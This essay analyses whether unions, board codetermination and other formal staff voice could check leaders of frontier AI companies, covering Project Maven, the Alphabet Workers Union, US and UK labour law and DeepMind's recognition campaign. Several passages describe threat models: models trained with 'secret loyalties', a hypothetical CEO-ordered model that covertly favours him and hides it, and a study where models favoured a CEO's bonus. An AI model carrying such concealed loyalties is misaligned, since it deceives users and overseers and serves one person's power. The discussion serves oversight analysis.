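# Unions, codetermination and formal staff voice as checks inside AI companies

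## What a staff check on an AI company would have to do

Staff voice is any formal arrangement through which a company's employees learn of, comment on, delay or decide company matters. Trade unions are the most familiar example. German law also gives employees seats on company boards, some firms are owned by their employees, and universities and hospitals leave certain decisions to their professional staff. AI companies here are the firms that develop the most capable general AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their employees have pressed since about 2018 for a say in what the companies build and for whom. It is harder to tell whether a formal say could restrain a leader who misused the company's own AI, and most of the evidence comes from other industries.

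Employees are natural candidates to act as a check on an AI company because they see its models first and the company needs their work. Companies use their newest models internally well before the public can try them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report on how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power, gives two examples. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had still not released it the following April. The most advanced future systems will also be used internally first, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on companies' use of their own models, including unreleased ones. Company safety policies and independent testers both concentrate on the point just before public release, a practice that METR, itself an independent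 tester, criticises in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Until then, an employee may be the only person able to notice something wrong.

In the constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic argues that people who grab power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens to cooperate, and that the attempt falters when enough of them refuse. Anthropic calls the people whose cooperation is needed the "many hands", and worries that advanced AI could do their work instead. Inside an AI company, the many hands are the engineers who write the training code, run the tests and keep the model online.

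### Leaving, speaking up and organising

An engineer who objects to a task can refuse it, resign, or go to a regulator or a journalist. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, provides the usual terms for these choices. Exit means leaving, and voice means staying and trying to change things. Loyalty is the attachment that makes members slower to leave and so sometimes more willing to complain first.

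Resigning works as a check when the employer notices the loss and cares about it. It works badly against secret misconduct, because someone who knows about it leaves, often bound by a non-disclosure agreement, and the team has one fewer objector. Whistleblowing does reveal the misconduct, but the disclosure usually comes late, happens only once, and harms the whistleblower.

Improvised action did rather well for a few years all the same. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, recounts how some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 against Project Maven, an AI contract with the US Department of Defense, and how the company announced in June that it would not renew. Belfield put such successes down partly to bargaining power, and checked it against five factors from labour economics. Four of them favoured the staff:

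- The products needed constant upkeep and depended on public goodwill.
- Replacements were hard to find.
- Demand for AI specialists outran supply, so that people with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year.
- Employees were willing to act. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, against 5% of tech workers generally.

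The structure of bargaining favoured the employers, because few tech workers had a union and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

That was the position in 2020, and the point about replacements now looks the least secure. Belfield expected the supply of graduates to grow. Davidson and colleagues worry instead that once AI systems can do AI research, a company could replace its researchers with them and leave only senior leaders with access to the best models. The researchers would then lose the bargaining power that comes from being scarce. Davidson and colleagues recommend that employees keep influence over AI development even after a company could manage without them, which is hard to imagine without some formal right.

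It is also doubtful that AI systems that took over the staff's work would take over their checking too. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) studied models that reported to a chief executive whose bonus depended on raising current earnings. The models were significantly more likely to recommend cutting investment, although they had no instruction, open or concealed, to favour the boss. The effect did not appear in a placebo version where the metric was irrelevant, and a generic disclosure of the conflict of interest did not eliminate it. This is modest evidence, because giving budget advice is very different from helping someone seize power.

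### What an institution adds

In an email that Belfield quotes, two anonymous Google employees described fighting one dubious project after another as "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". They were circulating a letter at the time against Dragonfly, a secret project to build a censored search engine for China.

A standing institution carries on after any particular campaigner quits. It can shelter the person who speaks, since a complaint can arrive under the institution's name. It may hold a right to information, where an individual has only what happens to cross their desk, and it has a spokesperson whom management has agreed, or has a legal duty, to hear. The labour economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff called this side of unions "collective voice", as distinct from their power to push up wages. Staff voice comes in five broad kinds:

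- Collective bargaining: a union that the employer recognises, by choice or under legal compulsion, negotiates binding terms for a defined group of staff, the bargaining unit. Google DeepMind's London staff have sought recognition.
- Codetermination: the law gives employees seats on the board, an elected works council with rights to information, consultation and sometimes consent, or both.
- Ownership and self-government: staff hold shares, vote on particular questions (Anthropic's employee vote is a recent case) or elect bodies that decide professional matters.
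- Internal safety bodies and channels: a committee reviews risky decisions, or an ombudsperson, a neutral official, hears concerns in confidence and usually cannot decide them.
- Rights over a single matter: a stop-work right halts work until someone else rules on it, and a right to know entitles staff to information about how the company uses and instructs its models.

### The decisions at stake

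Some of the decisions that such institutions might govern are much more visible than others. A military contract is hard to hide for long because it has a customer and a budget. Google's part in Maven came to light in March 2018, and the staff letter followed within weeks. The release of a model is public by nature. At OpenAI, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough, and a safety committee of the controlling non-profit can halt the release.

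Hardly anyone except staff can see how an AI company uses an unreleased model internally, and even most staff may not know when a few people have exclusive access. A chief executive could demand unrestricted access without monitoring, on grounds such as productivity or legal liability, and Davidson and colleagues think employees would find it hard to prevent this even if they wanted to.

Concealed model instructions are the hardest to detect. Model instructions are the documents, training targets and hidden prompts that tell a model how to behave and whom to serve. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), Kwon and colleagues say a model has a "secret loyalty" when its outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests, such as an AI company executive's, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret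 Loyalties* adds in its short definition that someone must have caused this on purpose. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train simple versions into openly available models, and that auditors who can only question the model from outside fail to detect them.

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed one employee for making the change without asking anyone for confirmation. Outsiders caught the change because xAI lets users see Grok's prompts. They cannot read the prompt of a model used internally, and an instruction that engineers train into a model does not appear in its prompt.

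This is a problem for anyone hoping to repeat the success against Maven. Thousands of employees could see and argue about the decision that campaign opposed, while a decision to conceal instructions in a model might involve only five people.

### The ordinary chain of authority

US company law gives employees no formal place in any of these decisions. Authority runs from the shareholders to the board, then to the chief executive, and then to the staff. Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the standard example, puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove directors, with or without cause. The bylaws or the board determine how officers are chosen, and the board traditionally appoints the chief executive and oversees the officers' work, according to *Functions And Powers Of Directors*. Shareholders do not run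 the business from day to day, and every other state has an equivalent of Delaware's rule that the board directs the business, as Open Casebook explains.

Directors owe fiduciary duties (legal duties to act loyally and carefully) to the corporation and its stockholders, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. The provisions on directors and officers in Delaware's corporation statute mention employees mainly as people who may write reports for the board or borrow money from the company.

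The law allows more than this. Under the Delaware Code, directors need not own shares unless the charter or bylaws require it, and a charter can give the board's powers to other people. A company's charter could therefore give staff board seats or board powers, if those who control the charter wanted it to. Anthropic and OpenAI have already changed the usual arrangement of power at the top of a company, though for other purposes. At Anthropic, a trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. At OpenAI, Stokel-Walker notes, a non-profit foundation appoints and removes every director of the commercial company.

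### The test

Suppose a chief executive sets out to misuse the company's best model. The case below is invented, but its steps follow a path Davidson and colleagues describe.

1. The chief executive asks a team of five engineers for a private version of the strongest model, which the company has not released. The stated reason is security and the executive's own productivity, and the team is to tell nobody.
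2. The engineers add concealed instructions. Where the chief executive's interests conflict with the company's, the model is to favour the chief executive and hide that it does so.
3. The altered version quietly replaces the standard model in internal use. It answers staff questions, reviews code and drafts papers for the board.
4. It helps to build the next model, and passes the concealed instructions on.

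In 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged that nobody could easily do this to a prominent model unnoticed, because the training takes so much technical work. They expect it to become much easier as AI takes over that work. But as long as the chief executive needs a human team, the outcome depends on which of four powers the people in and around that team have: to know, to object, to delay and to remove.

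For a staff check to work, people outside the small team have to learn of the request early enough to do something about it. In an ordinary company, those people might include whoever reviews the team's code or allocates its computing time. Davidson and colleagues would widen this group by having different teams write the model's instructions, turn them into training data and run the training, and by having several people review all the code. They concede that two people could still conspire. The kind of access people have also matters. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, but a team that could only query the model did not.

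Objecting means refusing or reporting without losing a job over it. The five engineers can refuse, but they would be refusing the person with the most influence over their careers, and the ordinary chain of authority gives them no right to bypass that person and go to the board.

Delaying the work means holding it up until someone independent of the chief executive has ruled on it. An engineer who works slowly can hold it up only until the chief executive finds another engineer. OpenAI's safety committee has explicit authority to halt a release, but the private version in the test is never released, and someone would first have to tell the committee that it exists.

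Removal means dismissing the chief executive, or replacing directors who refuse to do so. In an ordinary company this power belongs to the board and ultimately to the shareholders. Directors work largely from what officers and employees tell them, and the Delaware Code protects directors who rely on such reports in good faith. If nobody tells the board about a problem, it won't act, and its members may well have breached no duty. By the third step, the altered model is drafting some of what they read. Even a board that does act may fail. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. According to Stokel-Walker, an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors followed, and four days later Altman was back and most of the directors behind the dismissal were on their way out.

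## The Alphabet Workers Union and the limits of US labour law

The Google staff who fought Project Maven had no organisation that would outlast a campaign. In January 2021 some of their colleagues founded one, the Alphabet Workers Union, named after Google's parent company. It belongs to the Communications Workers of America (CWA), whose members also include staff of Verizon and AT&T. Fortune (2021) reported that the new union would collect dues, pay organisers and elect its own board. According to the union's *Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone who works for Alphabet in the US or Canada can join, including interns, temporary staff, subcontractors' employees, and managers below the rank of director.

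Membership rose quickly and then levelled off. *Alphabet Workers Announce Union*, a page from CODE-CWA, the CWA's campaign among tech workers, lists 200 members at the launch and more than 900 within a month. An older version of the union's *Frequently asked questions* gives over 1,100 in January 2022, and the current version gives "over a thousand". Alphabet had about 130,000 employees in 2021 and even more contract staff, so the union has probably never included 1% of the company's workers.

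Alphabet does not recognise the Alphabet Workers Union. US law obliges an employer to bargain with a union once a majority of workers in a suitable bargaining unit has chosen it, usually in an election run by the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the labour statute. Fortune (2022) explained that the union chose not to seek that status for Alphabet as a whole because it wanted to include everyone, whatever their contract. Reuters' *Google workers form small union, eyeing more protests over working conditions* pointed out at the launch that Alphabet can therefore ignore the union's demands. The company need not meet the union, give it information or sign anything.

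### What it won and what it only asked for

The union has won its clearest victories for contract workers, some of them through publicity alone. Members at data centres run by the contractor Modis won back hundreds of thousands of dollars in hazard pay in 2021, according to CODE-CWA's *In Response to Worker Demands*. In February 2023, thousands of contract workers who assess Google's search results and advertising got a raise to $15 an hour. The raise followed a Bloomberg report on their pay, according to Alba's *Thousands of Google contractors just got a raise after union protested* (2023).

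Formal bargaining has gone more slowly. Contract workers for Google Fiber in Kansas City voted nine to one for the union in March 2022 and became its first members with bargaining rights. The union didn't get its first contract until December 2024, and it covered a different group, the Accenture employees who write and illustrate Google's help pages. The Alphabet Workers Union's *Google Help Workers Ratify Collective Contract With Accenture* (2024) lists six weeks' severance, 30 days' notice of layoffs, guaranteed remote work, dismissal only for just cause, and a ban on keystroke and mouse monitoring. Bloomberg Law's *Google Contractors Reach Union Deal Banning Keystroke Monitoring* (2024) also describes a committee in which management must consider the workers' views on software tools.

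That contract covers about 25 people, and the team had about 130 when its union drive began. During the drive, Accenture announced cuts that would leave 40 people, and staff had to train their replacements in the Philippines and India, according to a team member quoted in Fortune (2023).

The union has mostly made requests on behalf of Google's own employees. Its job-security campaign, which began in late 2024, demanded guaranteed severance, voluntary buyouts before any compulsory layoffs and an end to performance quotas. Google then offered buyouts, first in one division and later across much of the company. It is unclear whether the union caused this. WLS-AM, a Chicago radio station, reported that a Google spokesperson would not say whether the first offer was a response to the union's demands. According to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Googlers for Job Security* page, the chief executive,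 Sundar Pichai, credited the thousands of staff who spoke up. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) noted that the June 2025 round of buyouts came with an order for many remote staff to return to the office.

In July 2026, more than 100 Google employees rallied at the company's headquarters with a petition that 4,500 employees had signed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). The demands still included guaranteed severance and, according to KQED (2026), making the buyouts established policy.

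The union has only made statements about military work, and the companies it addressed had no legal duty to reply. In December 2025 Google agreed to supply its Gemini models to the Department of War, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself. Google had already dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. The *AWU Statement on Google's Partnership with the U.S. Department of War* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025) objected that staff "have no way of knowing" which military applications their work would serve. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic stop prohibiting the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. The Alphabet Workers Union (2026) said many members feared that Google would give in to the same demand. The union and six other groups signed a joint statement calling on Google, Microsoft and Amazon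 to refuse such terms and to tell workers about contracts with agencies such as the immigration service (reproduced in Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands*, 2026).

### The joint-employer dispute

Contracting firms pay many of the people who work on Google's products, but Google may direct their work. Under a 2020 NLRB rule, two firms are joint employers, and both must bargain, if they share "substantial direct and immediate" control of essential terms such as pay, hours or supervision.

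The union first tried the rule on behalf of a team in Austin, Texas, that the contractor Cognizant employed to check data for YouTube Music. Henderson (2025) described what followed in *Alphabet Workers Union-Communication Workers of America v. National Labor Relations Board*, a ruling for the federal appeals court in Washington. The union petitioned for an election in October 2022. In March 2023 an NLRB official found that Google was a joint employer, and in April the team voted unanimously for the union. Google and Cognizant refused to bargain, because an employer can get a court to review a union's certification only by breaking the duty to bargain. In January 2024 the NLRB ruled the refusal unlawful. A month later the contract between the two companies, which they had extended several times, expired. Cognizant now does some of the same work overseas.

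In April 2025 the court dismissed the case as moot because no joint employment remained, and it cancelled the NLRB's order. Henderson called the timing "troubling" but held that letting a contract run out does not count as evading the court. Google never negotiated with the team, even though the team had won its vote, its certification and its case before the NLRB.

The Accenture writers are now trying the same route. They voted 26 to 2 for the union, and in April 2026 the NLRB's three members ordered Google to bargain with them and post a notice for 60 days (Murphy, Prouty and Mayer, *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC, as joint employers*, 2026). Google owes the workers nothing for the delay, because NLRB precedent rules out compensation for a refusal to bargain; board member Prouty would have overturned that precedent. In a statement published by SHRM, a human-resources association,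 Google said it would appeal because it "does not control the employment terms or conditions" of these workers. A lottery sent the case to the Ninth Circuit appeals court that month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Challenge to Joint Employer Ruling Heads to Ninth Cir* (2026). The Accenture contract expires on 1 January 2027.

### What an employer has to bargain over

Even if Google lost every one of these cases and had to bargain with all its staff, the law would limit what the union could negotiate over.

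Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. An employer may not punish employees for complaining about pay together, and banning them from discussing it is a classic violation. Fortune (2025) reported such a complaint from people who rate the output of Google's AI for the contractor GlobalLogic. After one of them circulated a union survey on pay and conditions, the company introduced a new policy on its internal "social spaces". Section 7 generally does not protect someone who complains purely on their own behalf.

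The duty to bargain is narrower, covering "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment" under section 8(d). In *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer had to bargain before handing its maintenance work to a contractor whose workers would do the same jobs in the same plant. Justice Potter Stewart agreed, but added that employers need not bargain over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as investing in labour-saving machinery.

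*First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981) took up much of that reasoning. A cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home in a dispute over fees and dismissed the staff who worked there. The Court sorted management decisions into three groups:

- Some barely touch the employment relationship, among them advertising, financing, and "product type and design". Employers decide these alone.
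- Others are almost entirely about that relationship, such as work rules or the order of layoffs. Employers must bargain over them.
- A decision to shut part of a business costs jobs but turns on profitability. Employers must bargain only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business.

The cleaning company did not have to bargain over dropping its customer, only over the effects on staff, such as severance.

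An employer may voluntarily discuss how a model behaves, which is a matter of product design, or whether to take a Pentagon contract, which is a choice of customer. But since *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), a union cannot hold up an agreement by insisting on such subjects. Employers can, however, be required to bargain over surveillance of staff. In 1997 the NLRB held that Colgate-Palmolive had to bargain over hidden cameras in its workplace, and the Accenture writers' ban on keystroke monitoring concerns a similar issue. A US union therefore has some claim to bargain over a company's internal use of AI where a model is used to monitor or assess employees.

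### Supervisors and managers

Section 7 protects "employees", a category from which Congress excluded supervisors in 1947. A supervisor is anyone who holds at least one of twelve listed powers, including the authority to hire, promote, discipline, assign or "responsibly to direct" other workers, and uses independent judgement in exercising it on the employer's behalf. In *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006), the NLRB ruled that hospital nurses who permanently ran a shift were supervisors, but that those who did so irregularly were not. It also held that people direct others "responsibly" only if they are held accountable for how the others perform. The Supreme Court separately excluded managerial employees, who make and carry out company policy, and in *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980) it applied that exclusion to a private university's professors.

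A job title doesn't determine whether someone is legally a supervisor. The Accenture bargaining unit, for example, includes "lead writers" but excludes supervisors. The effect on an AI research staff therefore depends on what its many team leads do. Suppose a staff of 1,000 has about 140 managers, each with seven direct reports. Nearly all of them would be supervisors in law. If the other 860 people work in project groups of five, and one person in each group is a technical lead who hands out tasks, there are another 170 or so leads. Excluding supervisors then removes 14% of the staff if the leads count as employees and 31% if they count as supervisors, though real companies' ratios will differ. The people who write a model's instructions or its release policy might also be excluded, as managerial employees.

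A union could still form without up to a third of the staff, but it would lose many of the people who hear of an unusual request first. The Alphabet Workers Union admits junior managers but warns them that they face "additional risks". An employer can generally dismiss a supervisor for union activity.

### Protest about what a product does

Staff who object to a military contract are usually worried about other people, but Section 7 protects them only if the protest also concerns their interests as employees. Two Supreme Court cases show how far that protection extends. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), workers at a paper company wanted to hand out a newsletter that attacked an anti-union law and a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The Court protected them because employees can pursue their interests through politics, but it warned that the link to their working lives can become too thin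 for Section 7 to apply. In the *Jefferson Standard* case (1953), television technicians in a labour dispute gave out leaflets that called their station's programmes second-rate without mentioning the dispute. The Court upheld their dismissal.

A leaflet saying only that Gemini should not help to wage war looks closer to the technicians' case. A demand that Google tell engineers what their own work is for, or let them decline a military assignment, has a better claim to legal protection because it concerns their jobs. The union's statements mix general objections to military use with demands about members' own work. Refusing the work is riskier than complaining about it, because employees who stay on the job but jointly turn down one task may be engaged in what the NLRB calls a partial strike, which section 7 does not protect.

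The union replies that it never depended on recognition. It calls itself "pre-majority" and argues that most American unions organised this way before the present law existed. It can still publicise grievances, pay organisers and supply lawyers to members who face retaliation. Its record partly supports this, since the search raters got their raise without an election, while the YouTube Music team won an election and lost its work. But the raters could prove that their pay was low, and a newspaper could report it.

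### The five engineers

If the test case happened at Google, the union would learn of the secret model only if someone on the team told it. One employee in a hundred is a member, so if membership is evenly spread, the chance that any of the five people on the team belongs is about 5%. Recognition would not add much. A recognised union can demand the information it needs for bargaining, but that ordinarily means pay scales or layoff plans and would be unlikely to include a model's training data.

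The engineers could object together, but their complaint would be that the chief executive is deceiving the company, which is hard to present as a matter of working conditions. Their case would be stronger if the altered model also spied on staff. Their team lead might have no protection. A union contract could help, even though the law does not require bargaining over the model. Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, but a just-cause clause like the Accenture writers' would let an engineer challenge a dismissal for refusing to conceal instructions, usually before an outside arbitrator.

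None of this would delay the project. An order requiring Google to bargain came 15 months after the YouTube Music team filed its petition, and it never took effect. A strike by the whole research staff might stop the project, but the staff would first have to know about the project, and union contracts commonly forbid strikes while they are in force. The union also has no vote on Alphabet's directors, so it could seek the chief executive's removal only by persuading the board or the shareholders, using whatever evidence the five engineers were willing to risk disclosing.

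## Google DeepMind's London staff and UK union recognition

Two unions are now seeking legal recognition to bargain for the London staff of Google DeepMind, the division that develops the Gemini models and has its headquarters in the city. They are the Communication Workers Union (CWU), through its branch for tech workers, and Unite, a large general union. In the US, the Alphabet Workers Union chose not to seek legal recognition for a whole group of Google's own staff. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) notes that no frontier AI company has a union yet.

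### The pledge and the Pentagon

The staff's main grievance is that Google dropped its commitments not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google published these commitments in 2018, after the protests over Project Maven, and removed them in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive at the time, co-wrote a blog post that cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*. By April 2025 about 300 London staff were seeking to join the CWU, the Financial Times reported.

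The two unions also campaigned across Google's British offices, but that campaign began over other matters. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cites the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations and worries about pay and disciplinary procedures. A joint application about Google UK had reached the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that rules on recognition, by November 2025, when it published *CAC Outcome* (2025). In May 2026 a spokesperson told Nolan that neither Google DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union.

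In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed a letter against the deal. The public argument was mostly about weapons and surveillance, but the letter also warned that AI systems "can centralize power", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

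Objecting individually had worked no better. Alex Turner, then a DeepMind researcher, sent Hassabis a proposal for a counteroffer to the Pentagon. Experts in military and surveillance law had praised the proposal, and Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. According to Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind*, they did not act on it before Google signed a contract with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Google said publicly that it still opposed using AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight", but Turner complained that the contract did not hold the Pentagon to this.

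### From the request to the filing

CWU members at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, and the two unions made their request to management on 5 May 2026. Only people who already belonged to the CWU voted. Many headlines announced that DeepMind staff had voted to unionise, but Google correctly replied that "there has been no vote to unionize". The result shows strong agreement among members but doesn't measure support among their colleagues.

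Google refused the request in a letter of 19 May but offered talks through Acas, the state-funded conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Google said it had declined a request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The campaign was about military contracts, but pay, hours and holiday are what British law can make an employer discuss.

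The talks failed. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, quotes John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, as saying that management treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". On 12 November the unions applied to the CAC, and organisers told colleagues to expect a ballot in the coming months. Google said it respected "the right of employees to make an informed decision" and had "acted in good faith from the outset". On 1 December, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) still described the ballot as coming soon.

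Reports differ on how many people the unions would represent, probably because they count different groups. Steinhorn's figure of 1,200 appears to cover the whole London office, while Bot Mutiny's figure of roughly 1,000 covers staff in "product-focused roles". The CWU has said "over 1,000", which is consistent with either figure.

### How the law can force recognition

The statutory procedure for union recognition is in Schedule A1 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992. The Employment Rights Act 2025 made the procedure considerably easier for unions.

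1. The union writes to the employer, which must have at least 21 workers. The employer has ten working days to accept, refuse or offer talks. An offer of talks opens a window of 20 working days, which the two sides can extend, as Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explained.
2. If this fails, the union applies to the CAC. At least 10% of the workers in the proposed bargaining unit must be members, a figure that the 2025 Act allows ministers to lower to as little as 2%. The union no longer has to show at this stage that a majority would probably favour recognition.
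3. The two sides try to agree on the bargaining unit. If they can't, the CAC decides, mainly by asking whether the unit is compatible with effective management.
4. If more than half of the unit are union members, the CAC can declare the union recognised without a ballot. Otherwise an independent scrutineer runs a secret ballot of everyone in the unit, and the union needs a majority of the votes cast. Before the 2025 Act, its supporters also had to make up at least 40% of the whole unit.
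5. Employer and union then agree on how they will bargain. If they fail, the CAC imposes a procedure that the courts can enforce.

The end of the 40% rule could decide the result at DeepMind. The organisers hope that more than half of the office will vote. If exactly half of a 1,200-strong unit takes part, 301 votes in favour would win, whereas the old rule would have required 480. The change in the second step also helps, because the unions now need far fewer people to commit themselves before the ballot. Their earlier *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked staff to sign because the unions had to show the CAC that a majority favoured their application.

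The early stages can move quickly. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge on 15 May 2025 and by 6 June had a ruling on whether its application could go ahead, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2025). Most applications pass this stage, according to the committee's *CAC Annual Report 2024 25*.

A dispute is more likely at the third step. The same CWU branch is seeking recognition for British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and could not agree with their formal employer on whether the unit should include managers. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) reports that the dispute then went to the CAC, which scheduled a hearing for 29 October. British law has no equivalent of the American rule that excludes supervisors, so DeepMind's technical leads could belong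 to the unit. But Google could argue that some of them should not, and a unit defined by "product-focused roles" might leave out people who do only research.

### What Google would still have to agree to

If the unions won the ballot, Google would have to negotiate over pay, hours and holiday. Schedule A1 limits compulsory bargaining to those subjects unless both sides agree to add others. Even on pay, Google would have to meet the unions and discuss their claims, but it would not have to accept them.

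The employer must also give a recognised union the information it needs for bargaining and consult it before making 20 or more people redundant at one workplace within 90 days. Union representatives get paid time off for their duties. These rights do not cover the choice of customers or the design of a model.

The staff's main demands all fall outside pay, hours and holidays, the three subjects on which the law can compel Google to bargain. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists the demands: an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, the return of the 2018 pledge, an independent ethics body, and an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds. According to the employees Steinhorn interviewed, management now argues that a union could negotiate only over holiday pay and hours. That is nearly right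 about what the law can compel, but Google could agree to discuss more, and a union that bargains over pay every year could regularly ask it to. The union could even offer to accept less money in exchange for a right to refuse.

The value of each concession would depend on how the parties write it down. British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally enforceable unless the parties state in writing that it is. But terms suited to an individual's employment contract can become part of that contract. A DeepMind engineer could therefore probably enforce a clearly worded right to refuse certain work. A restored pledge not to build weapons would be harder to enforce, and Google has already withdrawn such a pledge once.

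An ethics body would need its own information and some protection from management. Google promised an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014 and never disclosed who sat on it. In 2026 the company moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department, which raised fears about the team's access and independence, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The unions demand an "independent" body, but the published versions of the demand don't specify whether it could stop a project or only comment on it.

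A third union, Prospect, which represents professional and technical staff, is taking a friendlier approach to Google. British unions have had a legal right to enter workplaces to recruit since 30 October 2026, and employers that keep refusing risk fines of up to £500,000. Three days after the right took effect, Prospect announced an access agreement with Google. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Prospect can now meet staff online and in the company's offices, including its King's Cross headquarters. Google has more than 7,000 employees in the UK. Prospect signed a similar deal with Meta in September.

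Prospect hopes to recruit enough members to seek recognition, and wants a say over pay, flexible working and how the company rolls out AI. It too would need Google's consent to bargain over anything beyond the three compulsory subjects. Google said the agreement "builds on our established work with internal employee representative groups". The distinction between access and recognition matters to the other two unions because the CAC generally cannot accept an application covering workers for whom the employer already recognises an independent union.

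### The Lucas plan

British staff have tried before to bargain over what their company makes. In the mid-1970s Lucas Aerospace, an aircraft equipment supplier whose business was about half military, was cutting jobs. Its shop stewards, the workplace representatives elected by union members, had formed a joint committee across 17 sites and several unions. The committee surveyed its members about their skills, their machines and what they thought they should be making. In 1976 it published the result as an alternative corporate plan, with some 150 product ideas that included kidney dialysis machines, heat pumps and a vehicle that could run on both road and rail.

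Management rejected the plan because it preferred to stay with its existing business, and it would not negotiate with the joint committee, which it did not recognise. The campaign drew international attention and probably delayed some redundancies. In 1981 the company dismissed Mike Cooley, a design engineer and one of the plan's best-known authors.

The Lucas stewards had advantages that DeepMind's organisers lack, including established unions at every site and a detailed plan for what the company could sell instead, but they still could not make management discuss the plan. DeepMind's staff are asking for less in one respect, because someone who wants to decline a military project does not have to persuade the company to build anything else.

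### Refusing work on grounds of conscience

Germany's Federal Labour Court addressed this problem in a May 1989 ruling. Doctors employed by a pharmaceutical company had refused to work on an anti-nausea drug. The drug had an obvious use for cancer patients, but a company paper had also considered its market in a nuclear war, where it might suppress vomiting from radiation sickness. The doctors feared that it would keep soldiers fit to fight and make such a war look more manageable. The company dismissed them, and a lower court upheld the dismissals.

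The Federal Labour Court overturned that judgment, holding that an employer must take account of an employee's freedom of conscience when assigning work. The judges considered whether the doctors' conflict of conscience was serious and genuine, not whether they were right about nuclear war. They then weighed it against the company's interests, asking whether the doctors could have foreseen the conflict when they took the job, whether the company needed these particular people for the project, and whether the same problem would keep coming up.

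The company could still dismiss the doctors if it had no other suitable work for them, and the court sent the case back to establish whether it had any. A big AI company would find it hard to argue that it had no other work for an engineer. But someone who joins DeepMind in 2026 could hardly claim not to have expected military work.

British employees have no general right to refuse work they object to. They can refuse an unlawful order, and equality law protects some philosophical beliefs from discrimination. An AI engineer is testing the extent of that protection in a legal claim against Google. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*, the engineer left flyers around DeepMind's London offices about Google's work for Israel, emailed colleagues about the dropped pledge and urged them to unionise.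 The engineer claims that Google discriminated against them for believing that nobody should be complicit in war crimes, and that the flyers and emails were whistleblowing. Google disputes the account and had concluded, after the engineer's meetings with a manager, that the engineer had resigned. With a written right to refuse, future objectors would not have to argue such points before a tribunal.

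### What a strike could do

A union does not need recognition to call a strike in Britain, but the strike has to further a "trade dispute" about matters such as terms of employment. In 1977 a union threatened to stop the BBC from broadcasting the FA Cup final to South Africa, to protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning added that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused. In the House of Lords in 1982, Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated quarrel into a trade dispute simply by demanding that the employer add terms about it to employment contracts.

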